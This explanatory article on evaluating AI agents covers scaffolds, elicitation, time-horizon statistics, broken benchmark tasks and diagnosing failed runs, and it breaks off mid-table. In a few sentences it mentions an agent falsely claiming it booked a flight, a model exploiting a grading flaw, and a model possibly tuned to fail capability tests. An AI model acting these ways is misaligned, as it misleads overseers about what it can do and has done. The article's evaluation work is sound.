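# Finding the tasks an AI model fails and testing whether scaffolding helps

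## What is tested when a model is run in a scaffold

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or keep notes between conversations. To have a model repair software or work through a security exercise, engineers connect it to code that gives it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. This code is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. A model running in a scaffold is called an AI agent.

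AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers test agents to find out what a model can do, sometimes to improve a product and sometimes because they worry about misuse. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold. If the agent fails, the model may lack the skill, or the scaffold may have cut off the instructions, dropped an earlier result or ended the attempt too soon. Evaluators try to tell these causes apart by changing the scaffold and running the same model again.

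Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at a task is a run, which Anthropic calls a "trial". A model's output varies between runs, so evaluators usually do several. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. A grader, or scorer, judges the result from the transcript or from the state of the environment when the run ends. The two can conflict. For example, a flight-booking agent may say in its last message that it booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

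### One run from instruction to score

The run below is invented, but its steps match how a real scaffold works. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes that scaffold in *ReAct Agent*, a page in the manual for its testing software, Inspect. "ReAct" is short for reasoning and acting. The task is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must find a secret string of characters on a computer.

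1. The scaffold joins the task's instructions to a standing prompt, which asks the model to reason before it acts and to call a tool named "submit" once it has an answer. It adds descriptions of the other tools, here a command line and a text editor, and sends everything to the model.
2. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and requests a command that lists the files.
3. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a mistake can do little harm, and adds the output to the conversation.
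4. The model sees a compressed archive in the list and requests a command to unpack and search it. The scaffold runs that too. On a harder task this exchange might repeat a hundred times.
5. The model finds the string, writes that it will now submit it, and stops without calling the tool.
6. The scaffold detects a reply with no tool call in it and sends a stock message: carry on, or submit if the task is complete.
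7. The model calls "submit" with the string.
8. The scaffold passes the answer to the task's scorer, which checks it for the correct string and returns a 1.

The model had solved the task by step 5. Some other ReAct scaffolds end the loop as soon as the model stops calling tools, and the same output would have scored zero in such a scaffold.

Other settings also matter, though they are easy to overlook. Inspect's agent gets one submission by default, but an evaluator can allow three, so that the model is told when an answer is wrong and the run continues. This differs from making three separate runs and checking whether any succeeded, because the model keeps everything it has learned and knows that its first answer was wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Agent Basics* recommends always setting a limit on messages, time or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), so that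 a run ends even if the model gets stuck in a loop. A limit on tokens is called the run's token budget, and it is separate from the model's context window, which is how much text the model can take in at once. When the window fills up, Inspect's agent ends the run by default, but an evaluator can have it drop old messages or replace them with a summary instead.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, write the division of labour as

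$$\text{agent} = \langle M, H \rangle, \qquad H = \langle I_{\text{obs}},\, C,\, L,\, I_{\text{act}},\, S,\, V \rangle$$

where $M$ is the model and $H$ the harness. In the capture-the-flag run, $I_{\text{obs}}$ turns the machine's output into text for the model. $C$ selects what goes into each request. $L$ is the loop, with its stock message and its stopping rule, and $I_{\text{act}}$ turns a command on the page into a command that runs. $S$ stores the history, and $V$ covers the checks and restraints, such as the sandbox and the budget. The model's part is to reason over the text it receives and propose the next action. In this run that was everything that made the exercise hard, since nothing in $H$ held a clue to where the flag was. A scaffold could take over some of that work as well, say by unpacking and searching every archive automatically, and then a success would be weaker evidence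 about the model.

### "Without a scaffold" means with less of one

If an evaluator removed $H$ altogether, the model would read the instructions and write a sensible first command, but nothing would run it. Every model would score zero, however able. Testing the bare model therefore almost never makes sense for an agent task, although it does for a question that needs only a written answer.

The "without" condition in a published comparison is normally a simple scaffold. For example, SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports that agents must resolve, has a separate leaderboard called Bash Only. Its maintainers created it to compare the models themselves, because entries on the main leaderboard use all sorts of elaborate scaffolds. Models on Bash Only still run in a scaffold, which includes an agent loop and the command line it gives the model. The maintainers describe this setting as having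 no special scaffold structure, "just a simple ReAct agent loop". The software is called mini-swe-agent, and its *The minimal AI software engineering agent* puts the agent itself at about 100 lines of code, with a bit more for the environment, the connection to the model and the script that starts a run.

Write $p(M,H,t)$ for the chance that model $M$ in scaffold $H$ solves task $t$ within a given token budget. A test "with and without" some added structure estimates

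$$p(M,H_1,t) - p(M,H_0,t)$$

where $H_0$ is the baseline scaffold and $H_1$ the baseline plus the addition. The difference depends on what $H_0$ already contains, and evaluators do not agree on that. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, set a floor in its guidelines: the model must at least be able to reason in writing before it answers, use a command line and see the output, and have some way of coping with tasks too long for its context window. Inspect's agent with default settings fails the last of these. An evaluator who adds automatic summaries to it could report an improved scaffold, while for METR the same addition would only bring it up to the minimum.

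A simple baseline can be strong. The AI Security Institute recommends ReAct as the yardstick for more complex agents and warns that it can be surprisingly difficult to hand-tune one that does better over a diverse set of tasks. But a simple baseline is not neutral. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules by trying things, and its designers deliberately gave it a generic harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigated why the company's models did so badly on it. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work each game out afresh at every move. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores,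 but any harness has to either keep or discard old reasoning and messages, and both options are design decisions.

### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

Whether such a decision was a good one depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They may want to know how several models compare under equal conditions, what one model could do if someone worked at getting the best out of it, or how a particular system will perform once people are using it. People often quote a single score as if it were the answer to all three questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a convenient example because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in three set-ups and described them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026.

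ARC Prize compares models using its Standard harness. Every model gets the same minimal interface and must decide what to keep in its visible notes. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness at its maximum reasoning effort (the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers).

A test meant to predict how a deployed system will behave needs to use the settings its users will have. ARC Prize's second set-up, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT and Codex. With this set-up, Astra scored 98.6% at the same reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower one. The tasks are still puzzle games, though, so a company that wants to know how an agent will handle its customers' complaints has to test it on similar complaints.

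Evaluators have the most freedom when they ask what a model could do with good elicitation, because they can use anything that brings out more of its ability. The third set-up, a harness called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. For one maze game with guards and patrols, Astra built a maze solver, then a solver for combat, then one for the patrols, along with a script to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them with its human results because the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. That difference matters much less when the question is what Astra could accomplish for a user who gave it a computer.

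A score of 99.9% in one set-up shows that the model can do at least that well on these games, provided the scaffold did not do the solving. But comparing scores from different set-ups can easily mislead. When Astra came out, its 99.9% was widely compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW, a technology news site, explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW had itself published the comparison earlier without that caveat. When both models run in the Standard harness, the scores compare the models themselves, and the gap is still very large, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

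*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates how a model generates its outputs from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, whichever question is being tested. How far to standardise prompts and settings for generation depends on the goal, because testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

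### What counts as elicitation

Running a model in a scaffold is a form of elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines such experiments as "designed to unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training, in order to understand its capability profile. Scaffolds are one technique on the institute's list. The others are prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. METR adds fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The institute is mainly concerned about underestimating a model, and it has some reason to be, since it cites research in which such techniques helped about as much as five to twenty times more training compute.

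METR gives more specific reasons for testing an enhanced model. Someone may steal the model or modify it. Even if nobody can, users of a widely released model will try a great many prompts and tools, and an evaluator cannot easily set an upper limit on what they will discover. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

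The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation almost as the institute does, but with a different aim. In its guide, elicitation serves to measure capabilities "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective", which, according to the glossary, does not always mean looking for the upper bound. An evaluator who wants to know how reliable a model is in ordinary use still has to elicit, if only to make sure that a poor prompt is not lowering the result, but does not need to find the best possible scaffold. (The Network left agent evaluations outside the guide's scope but noted that many of its practices apply to them.) The institute's practice is closer to the Network's aim than its references to upper limits suggest, because it also uses elicitation to estimate what different kinds of attacker could get from a model, and an attacker with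 little skill or computing power will get less than the maximum.

Under the wider definition, how much elicitation an evaluator needs depends on the claim they want to make. A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous needs a great deal. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measured and the higher performance that better elicitation would have obtained. It cannot be measured directly, because the evaluator did not do that better elicitation. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability. The International Network warns that elicitation can overfit, meaning that evaluators tune the prompts and scaffold so closely to the tasks being tested that the gain disappears on other tasks.

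### The order of work

An evaluator who suspects that a scaffold is holding a model back first looks for borderline tasks, which the same model in the same scaffold solves in some runs and fails in others. The model evidently has most of what it needs for these tasks, and the evaluator can compare failed transcripts with successful ones. The evaluator then reads the failures and separates those with an easy fix from those without. It makes sense to build new scaffolding only after this diagnosis, because a scaffold that doesn't target a particular weakness is hard to learn from even when the score goes up.

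Evaluators build the scaffold using a development set of tasks, on which they may study failures and adjust the scaffold as often as they like. They then compare the baseline and the new scaffold on a test set that they have not used during development. METR's guidelines follow this order, with repeated rounds of repair before the test. At the time, METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using the method.

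If a new scaffold raises the model's score on the test set, the model may have had the ability all along, or the scaffold may now be doing part of the task. A task the model still fails may be beyond its ability, or the evaluators may not have thought of a scaffold that would help.

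## Finding the tasks a model only sometimes solves

An evaluator could find borderline tasks by running the model many times on every task, but one run on a long task can take hours, so it helps to know roughly where to look. Models succeed less often as tasks get harder, and most borderline tasks lie in the range of difficulty where the success rate is falling. To find that range, the evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the model under test.

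### Human working time as a scale of difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. Their organisation, METR, paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the longer tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one and four hours give a length of two hours. One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, took about 3 seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for a graphics processor took 8 hours.

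AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. METR scored each run as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon describes task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter.

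Take an invented model with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length (so the logarithms are to base 2):

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 60 minutes | 65% |
| 120 minutes | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 35% |
| 480 minutes | 23% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it should solve some 30-minute tasks and some eight-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in real models.

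### Why the middle of the curve is informative

The method borrows from item response theory, which statisticians developed for analysing exams. Its standard formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the person taking the exam, $b$ the difficulty of the question, and $a$ how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. METR's curve is the same formula with $\theta = \log h$, $b = \log t$ and $a = \beta$. Exam statisticians estimate $b$ from the candidates' answers, whereas METR takes it from human working times, so it can place a task on the scale before any model has tried it. An evaluator who has no human times can fall back on the older approach and estimate difficulty from the results of earlier models. This takes a fair number of models and runs, and the resulting scale reflects whatever those models happened to be good at.

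Item response theory also shows how much one run reveals about $\theta$. When ability rises a little, the chance of success rises by $a\,p(1-p)$ per unit of ability. The random variation in a single pass-or-fail result has variance $p(1-p)$. Statisticians define the information in a run as the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which comes to

$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.05$ it is about a fifth as large, so an evaluator would need about five times as many runs to learn the same amount. Tasks that the model always passes or always fails contribute almost nothing.

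In this formula, $p$ is the model's success rate on that particular task, and the task's length is only a rough guide to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the remaining third. Tasks near the horizon are therefore a good place to look for borderline ones, but most of them will not be borderline.

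Part of the scatter comes from errors in the task lengths. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has been timed completing a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. In the invented example above, an error of a factor of four would change a predicted success rate of 50% to 77% or 23%.

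The fitted curve can also misplace the point where success drops. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The model's occasional failures on trivial tasks had been flattening the whole curve, and without them the curve could fall more steeply on long tasks. An evaluator who only wants to find borderline tasks can avoid most of this problem by looking at the raw success rate in each band of task length.

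Raw scores can also show which failed tasks a model nearly solves. Some of METR's tasks have a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, which METR converts to a pass or a fail using a threshold based on human performance. An agent that gets nine-tenths of the way to the threshold in every run has the same pass rate, zero, as one that makes no progress. But a modest improvement to the scaffold might be enough for the first agent to pass.

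### How many runs are enough

When METR reports that GPT-5 "always" or "never" solved a task, it relies on a small number of runs. METR currently launches six per task. If a model's true success rate on a task is 10%, the chance that it fails all six runs is $0.9^6$, or 53%, so the task will look impossible more often than not. An evaluator who sees zero successes in six runs can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 39%, because $(1-0.39)^6$ is about 0.05. Bringing that bound below 10% takes 29 runs without a success.

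Six runs are much better at finding tasks in the middle. A task with a true rate of 50% gives six identical results only about 3% of the time. A sensible way to spend a limited budget is therefore to do a few runs on everything and then many more on the tasks with mixed results, plus a sample of the tasks with none. The later runs should supply the success rates, because an evaluator who picks out tasks for their results in the first batch has partly picked out good and bad luck. (For the same reason, rerunning only the failed tasks raises a score even if nothing about the agent has changed.)

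Experiments with one run per task leave this variation unexplained. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran nine combinations of model and scaffold once on each of 642 software tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variance in success and failure, while differences between models and between scaffolds together accounted for about 3%. The paper calls the remaining 65% task-by-run variation. Because each combination had only one attempt at each task, that 65% includes both chance and cases where one model consistently does poorly on a particular task. Someone building a scaffold would most like to find those cases, but separating them from chance takes repeated runs.

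### Grouping tasks by skill

A list of borderline tasks is easier to act on if the evaluator can see what the tasks have in common. The simplest approach is to label each task by the skill it requires, such as reverse engineering or debugging, and compare success rates between labels. EvalTree, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, automates this. A language model writes a short description of the skill each task requires. The software then groups similar descriptions into clusters and splits each cluster again, which gives a tree of broad skills divided into narrower ones. It searches the tree for branches where the tested model's success rate is significantly below a chosen threshold. These branches make up a weakness profile, a list of skills at which the model seems to do badly.

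A low success rate in a group may only mean that its tasks are long. In the invented example, a group of networking tasks with a 35% success rate looks weak beside an overall rate of 50%, but if the tasks all take people four hours then 35% is exactly what the curve predicts. Kwa and colleagues adjust for this with what they call the excess success rate,

$$\frac{S_{\text{observed}} - S_{\text{predicted}}}{S_{\text{predicted}}}$$

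which measures how much better or worse an agent does on a task than its length would suggest. Even after this adjustment, the results of different models had an average correlation of 0.40. Some tasks are evidently harder for AI agents in general than their length implies. An evaluator who wants to find the weaknesses of one model should therefore check whether other models have the same trouble.

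Kwa and colleagues also looked for what such tasks have in common by marking each of the longer tasks for 16 features of "messiness", such as whether it involved a novel situation or a limited resource that the agent could use up. For each additional feature, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that length didn't explain, but the result suggests that the label for a group of tasks can describe the conditions of the work as well as its subject.

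METR's latest measurements, from November 2026, point to a weakness of this kind. They include tasks that require judgement and whose answers software cannot simply check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are limited evidence about a skill as broad as judgement.

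Evaluators are more likely to mistake noise for weakness when they sort tasks into smaller groups. Suppose a model has no weak areas and a 50% chance of solving each task. An evaluator runs it once on each of 120 tasks and sorts the tasks into 20 groups of six. The chance that the model solves no more than one task in a given group is 11%, so about two of the 20 groups should have a score that low, and the chance of at least one is 90%. If the evaluator then builds a scaffold for that apparent weakness and tests it on the same skill, the score will probably rise even if the scaffold does nothing, because the first result was unusually low.

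A real example may be Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 0% on METR tasks that take a person two to four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the time-horizon measure, suggests that this range contained only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests. If so, the score might reflect a weakness in cybersecurity or bad luck, and it would not show that the model fails every task that takes a person three hours.

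Extra runs on the same six tasks would estimate the model's success rate on those tasks more precisely, but the evaluator wants to know about the skill, and six tasks may be a poor sample of it, especially if several are variants of one another. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of related tasks. When it calculates confidence intervals, it resamples whole families first, then tasks, then runs. The best way to check a suspected weakness is usually to write new tasks that require the same skill and see whether the model does badly on those too.

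### Removing broken tasks

Some of the tasks a model never solves are tasks that nobody could solve as written. The tests may check for something the instructions don't mention, or the grading software may crash. Because every model fails these broken tasks, they make up a larger share of a better model's failures. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, 10 of which reject every correct answer. A model that solves 90% of the other 190 fails 29 tasks in total, about a third of them broken. If it solved 99% instead, it would fail about 12, including the 10 broken ones.

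OpenAI's audits in 2026 found broken tasks in two widely used coding benchmarks. The first was SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had already screened. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* examined 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. In July OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor, were also broken. Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. In June the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them.

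Dan and colleagues went through all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480, or 66%. That is not the share of tasks that gave wrong results, because for 223 of the 480 the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop the software running thousands of unrelated tests. An evaluator who checks only the failures will miss some of the other defects, which made tasks too easy because the instructions gave away the solution or the tests missed part of the required work.

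One of the repaired tasks asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. The original instructions implied that when an application's name is unreadable, the agent should use the name of its folder. Agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No earlier combination of model and scaffold had passed. Once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved the task. Anyone who had blamed the earlier failures on the model might have built a scaffold to help it with file handling.

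Their screening procedure is one that other evaluators could copy, at least on a smaller scale:

- The reference solution has to pass and an empty submission has to fail.
- A language model compares the instructions with the tests and flags mismatches.
- Strong agents attempt the task, and another model reads the failed runs and judges whether the agent or the task was at fault. This caught 39 tasks that the comparison of documents had missed.
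- An engineer checks each flag. Of the 200 flagged tasks, 45 turned out to have nothing wrong with them in the way the flag claimed.
- If someone rewrites the instructions, a second engineer who has not seen the original solves the task from the new text alone.

The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. An evaluator with less time should start with the tasks that every model fails, because any unsolvable task will be among them.

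Tasks with mixed results also need checking, because faulty grading can make it look as if the model only sometimes solves a task. If a test fails at random, a model that writes the same correct solution six times may pass four times and fail twice. No scaffold will fix this, though one might appear to if most of the random failures occur in the baseline runs. The opposite error occurs when a model exploits a flaw in the grading to pass a task it has not solved. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such runs.

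### When the hard tasks run out

Finding borderline tasks requires a benchmark hard enough for the model to fail some of it. Few such tasks remain for the strongest models. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By February, METR described the enlarged collection as "now nearly saturated" in a progress report (METR, 2026). In May METR added a warning to its published results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

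The position of the curve depends mostly on tasks the model sometimes fails. If nearly all the tasks are easy for the model, a few long ones determine the result. METR's note on its assumptions reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from five machine-learning tasks called RE-Bench, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

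Errors in the human times add to the problem for the longest tasks, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. A model that passes them therefore gets too much credit. METR thinks correcting for this might lower the horizons of the leading models by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

METR has since moved towards harder and more varied tests. For its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Five tasks can show what a model does on demanding work, but they are too few to show how its success rate falls as tasks get harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update,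 in November. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection, along with more open-ended ones.

Evaluators who cannot commission new tasks sometimes select the hardest ones they already have. Dan and colleagues did this with 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the 51 and Gemini only 30. A small set of suitable tasks can show a difference between models that doesn't appear on hundreds of easy ones. However, if a model's own failures were used to choose the tasks, it may do worse on them than on equally hard tasks chosen another way.

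### Borderline tasks magnify gains

Borderline tasks are useful for testing a scaffold because they show small improvements clearly, but this also makes gains look larger than they would on a whole benchmark. The effect is easiest to calculate in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Ability and difficulty are additive on this scale because the logit is the quantity inside the exponential in both formulas above.

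Suppose a scaffold adds 0.5 logits on every task:

| Success before | Success after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and the model solves 80 of them 95% of the time, 80 of them 5% of the time and 40 of them half the time. The same scaffold raises the score by 12 points on the 40 borderline tasks and by 4.4 points on the whole benchmark. Both numbers are correct, but an evaluator who reports the 12-point gain should say how they chose the tasks, or readers will assume that the scaffold helps as much on other tasks.

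Time horizons also make a modest improvement look large. With the slope of 0.6 logits per doubling from the earlier example, a scaffold that adds 0.5 logits lengthens the model's horizon from two hours to about three and a half, an increase of nearly 80%.

These figures assume that a scaffold helps equally on every task, measured in logits, but real scaffolds often don't. If the baseline cuts off a file that the agent must read in full, the model may fail every run, then pass every run once it can read the whole file. A list of borderline tasks would miss this one, so it helps to keep a sample of the never-solved tasks, excluding broken ones, and read their transcripts too.

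## Diagnosing why runs fail

After finding some borderline tasks, an evaluator has to work out what went wrong in the failed runs. The last error in a transcript is easy to spot, but it often results from an earlier one.

Suppose an agent has to repair a data pipeline that collects each day's sales records from a chain of shops and adds up the revenue. For a week the total has been too low because one shop has started writing its dates with the day first. The import stage reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, and a later filter discards the record because it looks a month old. When the agent first runs the pipeline, the log includes a warning that the import stage had to guess this shop's date format.

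In a typical failed run, the agent works out that records disappear at the filter, decides that the filter is too strict and loosens it. A test then fails because old records now count twice, and the agent uses the rest of its token budget trying to remove the duplicates. The agent went wrong when it blamed the filter. By then the scaffold, which drops the oldest messages once a conversation gets long, had already removed the log with the warning. Someone who started from the last error might miss this and conclude that the agent is bad at handling duplicates.

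### Finding the step that decided a run

*CORRECT* (2025), a paper on errors in multi-agent systems, calls a step in a failed run decisive if correcting it would have turned the run into a success. The goal is to find the earliest decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives AI judges practical rules for choosing it. If a later step only repeats or amplifies a mistake, the judge should pick the step that introduced it. The judge should also prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to act correctly and still went wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) adds that a search that finds nothing counts as an error only if it repeats a search that already failed.

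The rule about information matters for the pipeline because the agent no longer had the warning when it blamed the filter. A reader can notice this only if they know what the scaffold sent to the model at each step, which may be less than the full transcript.

Judgements of this kind are unreliable even when the reader is careful. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked them by restarting failed runs from the middle. In their main experiment, mini-swe-agent attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each, using a fairly small open model. The agent solved 77 of the tasks every time and 28 never. Shen and colleagues took failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times. They rebuilt the state of the machine after various steps, let the agent continue from each of those points many times, and counted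 the successes. This estimates

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, and the agent has only its remaining budget. In a failed run, $V$ starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero. A large drop marks a step that cost the agent the task. The method is expensive, at 331 continuations per run on average.

Four AI judges read 47 of these failed runs and named the first mistake in each. The agent's chance of success did not fall after 66% of the steps they named, and only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step where it fell most. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator rarely made that error, but the chance of success also did not fall after 5 of the 10 human-labeled steps that were tested.

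The location of the largest drop was uncertain in most runs, because only 13 of the 47 had the full number of continuations on both sides of it. The measure can also miss a mistake that the agent makes nearly every time, because the agent's chance of success is already low beforehand and hardly falls when it makes the mistake. A judge can therefore be right about an error that shows no drop, especially if the error comes from a systematic weakness, the kind a scaffold might correct. Still, an evaluator should treat a diagnosis from one transcript as a guess and look for the same pattern in other runs.

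### Counting how far runs get

One way to compare many runs is to divide the task into milestones and count how many runs reach each one. Suppose the pipeline agent makes 20 runs:

| Milestone | Runs that reach it | Share of runs that reached the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the wrong total | 19 | 95% |
| Find the stage where records disappear | 17 | 89% |
| Trace the cause | 5 | 29% |
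| Write a fix that handles the new dates | 4 | 80% |
| Pass all the tests | 4 | 100% |

Multiplying the conditional rates in the last column gives the overall success rate of 20%. The weak step is tracing the cause, where 12 of 17 runs fail. A longer report might show only that 16 runs failed the tests, and readers would not know what to improve.

Milestones work best if the evaluator sets them before reading the runs and can check them without relying on the agent's claims. Software can check whether a fix works, but a person usually has to judge whether the agent traced the cause, by reading what it wrote and looking at which part of the code it changed. Every successful run also has to pass through the milestones in order, or the conditional rates mean little.

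The evaluator then compares the transcripts of runs that failed at the weak step with those of runs that got past it. In all 12 runs that failed there, the scaffold had dropped the log from the conversation before the agent started looking for a cause. In four of the five that succeeded, the log was still in the conversation, and in the fifth the agent reran the import stage and read the warning then. This suggests that the agent can trace the cause if it has the log.

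If some improvement raised the rate at this step from 29% to 90%, and the other rates stayed the same, the agent would complete

$$0.95 \times 0.89 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 1.00 \approx 0.61$$

or about 61% of its runs instead of 20%. But the later rates may not stay the same. The 80% comes from only five runs, and a 95% confidence interval for it stretches from about 38% to 96%. That alone would put the completion rate anywhere from 29% to 74%.

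Those five runs are also unlikely to be typical. Most of them reached the weak step quickly, while the log was still in the conversation, so they had more of their token budget left to write and test a fix. The runs that an improved scaffold would help are longer and have less budget left. If they manage the fix only 40% of the time, while runs like the original five still manage it 80% of the time, the completion rate would be about 41%. Removing one obstacle can also reveal another that few runs had previously reached.

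### METR's three classes of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures into three classes by how hard they will be to fix. An evaluator cannot tell this from where runs fail.

A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, the scaffold may cut off part of the task's instructions, or the agent may submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. METR also counts ethical refusals as spurious, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them.

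A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. The model may reason incorrectly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in its context.

A tradeoff failure is easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm or fail to work on others. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens, while one that checks less will make more mistakes on delicate work. Or a browsing tool may misread certain websites, each of which needs its own handling. Repairing the tool for the one website in the test would not help on the others, so this is a tradeoff failure, even though it looks like a bug and METR counts bugs as spurious.

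METR gives three signs that a model's bad habit is spurious. First, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it. Second, GPT-4, a model of the time, could learn to recognise examples of it with high accuracy. Third, the failure recurs, mostly in the same direction. If a model always assumes that a task should be easier than it is, one sentence in the prompt might correct it. If its estimates of how many tokens an approach will take are sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low, no single correction will help, and METR counts the failure as real. The same reasoning applies to missing knowledge. An evaluator can put today's date in every prompt, but a hint that helps with only one task is not a general fix.

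In the pipeline failure, the model could not use the log because the scaffold had removed it. METR classes the loss of information through dropping or summarising old messages as a tradeoff, since a scaffold that kept everything would run out of context on long tasks. The failure would be real if the log had stayed in the conversation and the model had ignored it, as in METR's example of a model that struggles to use earlier information. It would be spurious if a bug had made the scaffold drop messages sooner than its settings allowed. The agent could end up struggling with the same duplicates in all three cases.

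The class decides what the evaluator may do about a failure:

| Class | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix all of them | Fix the problem and rerun, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | Make a serious attempt to improve the scaffold or train the model | Leave it as a failure |
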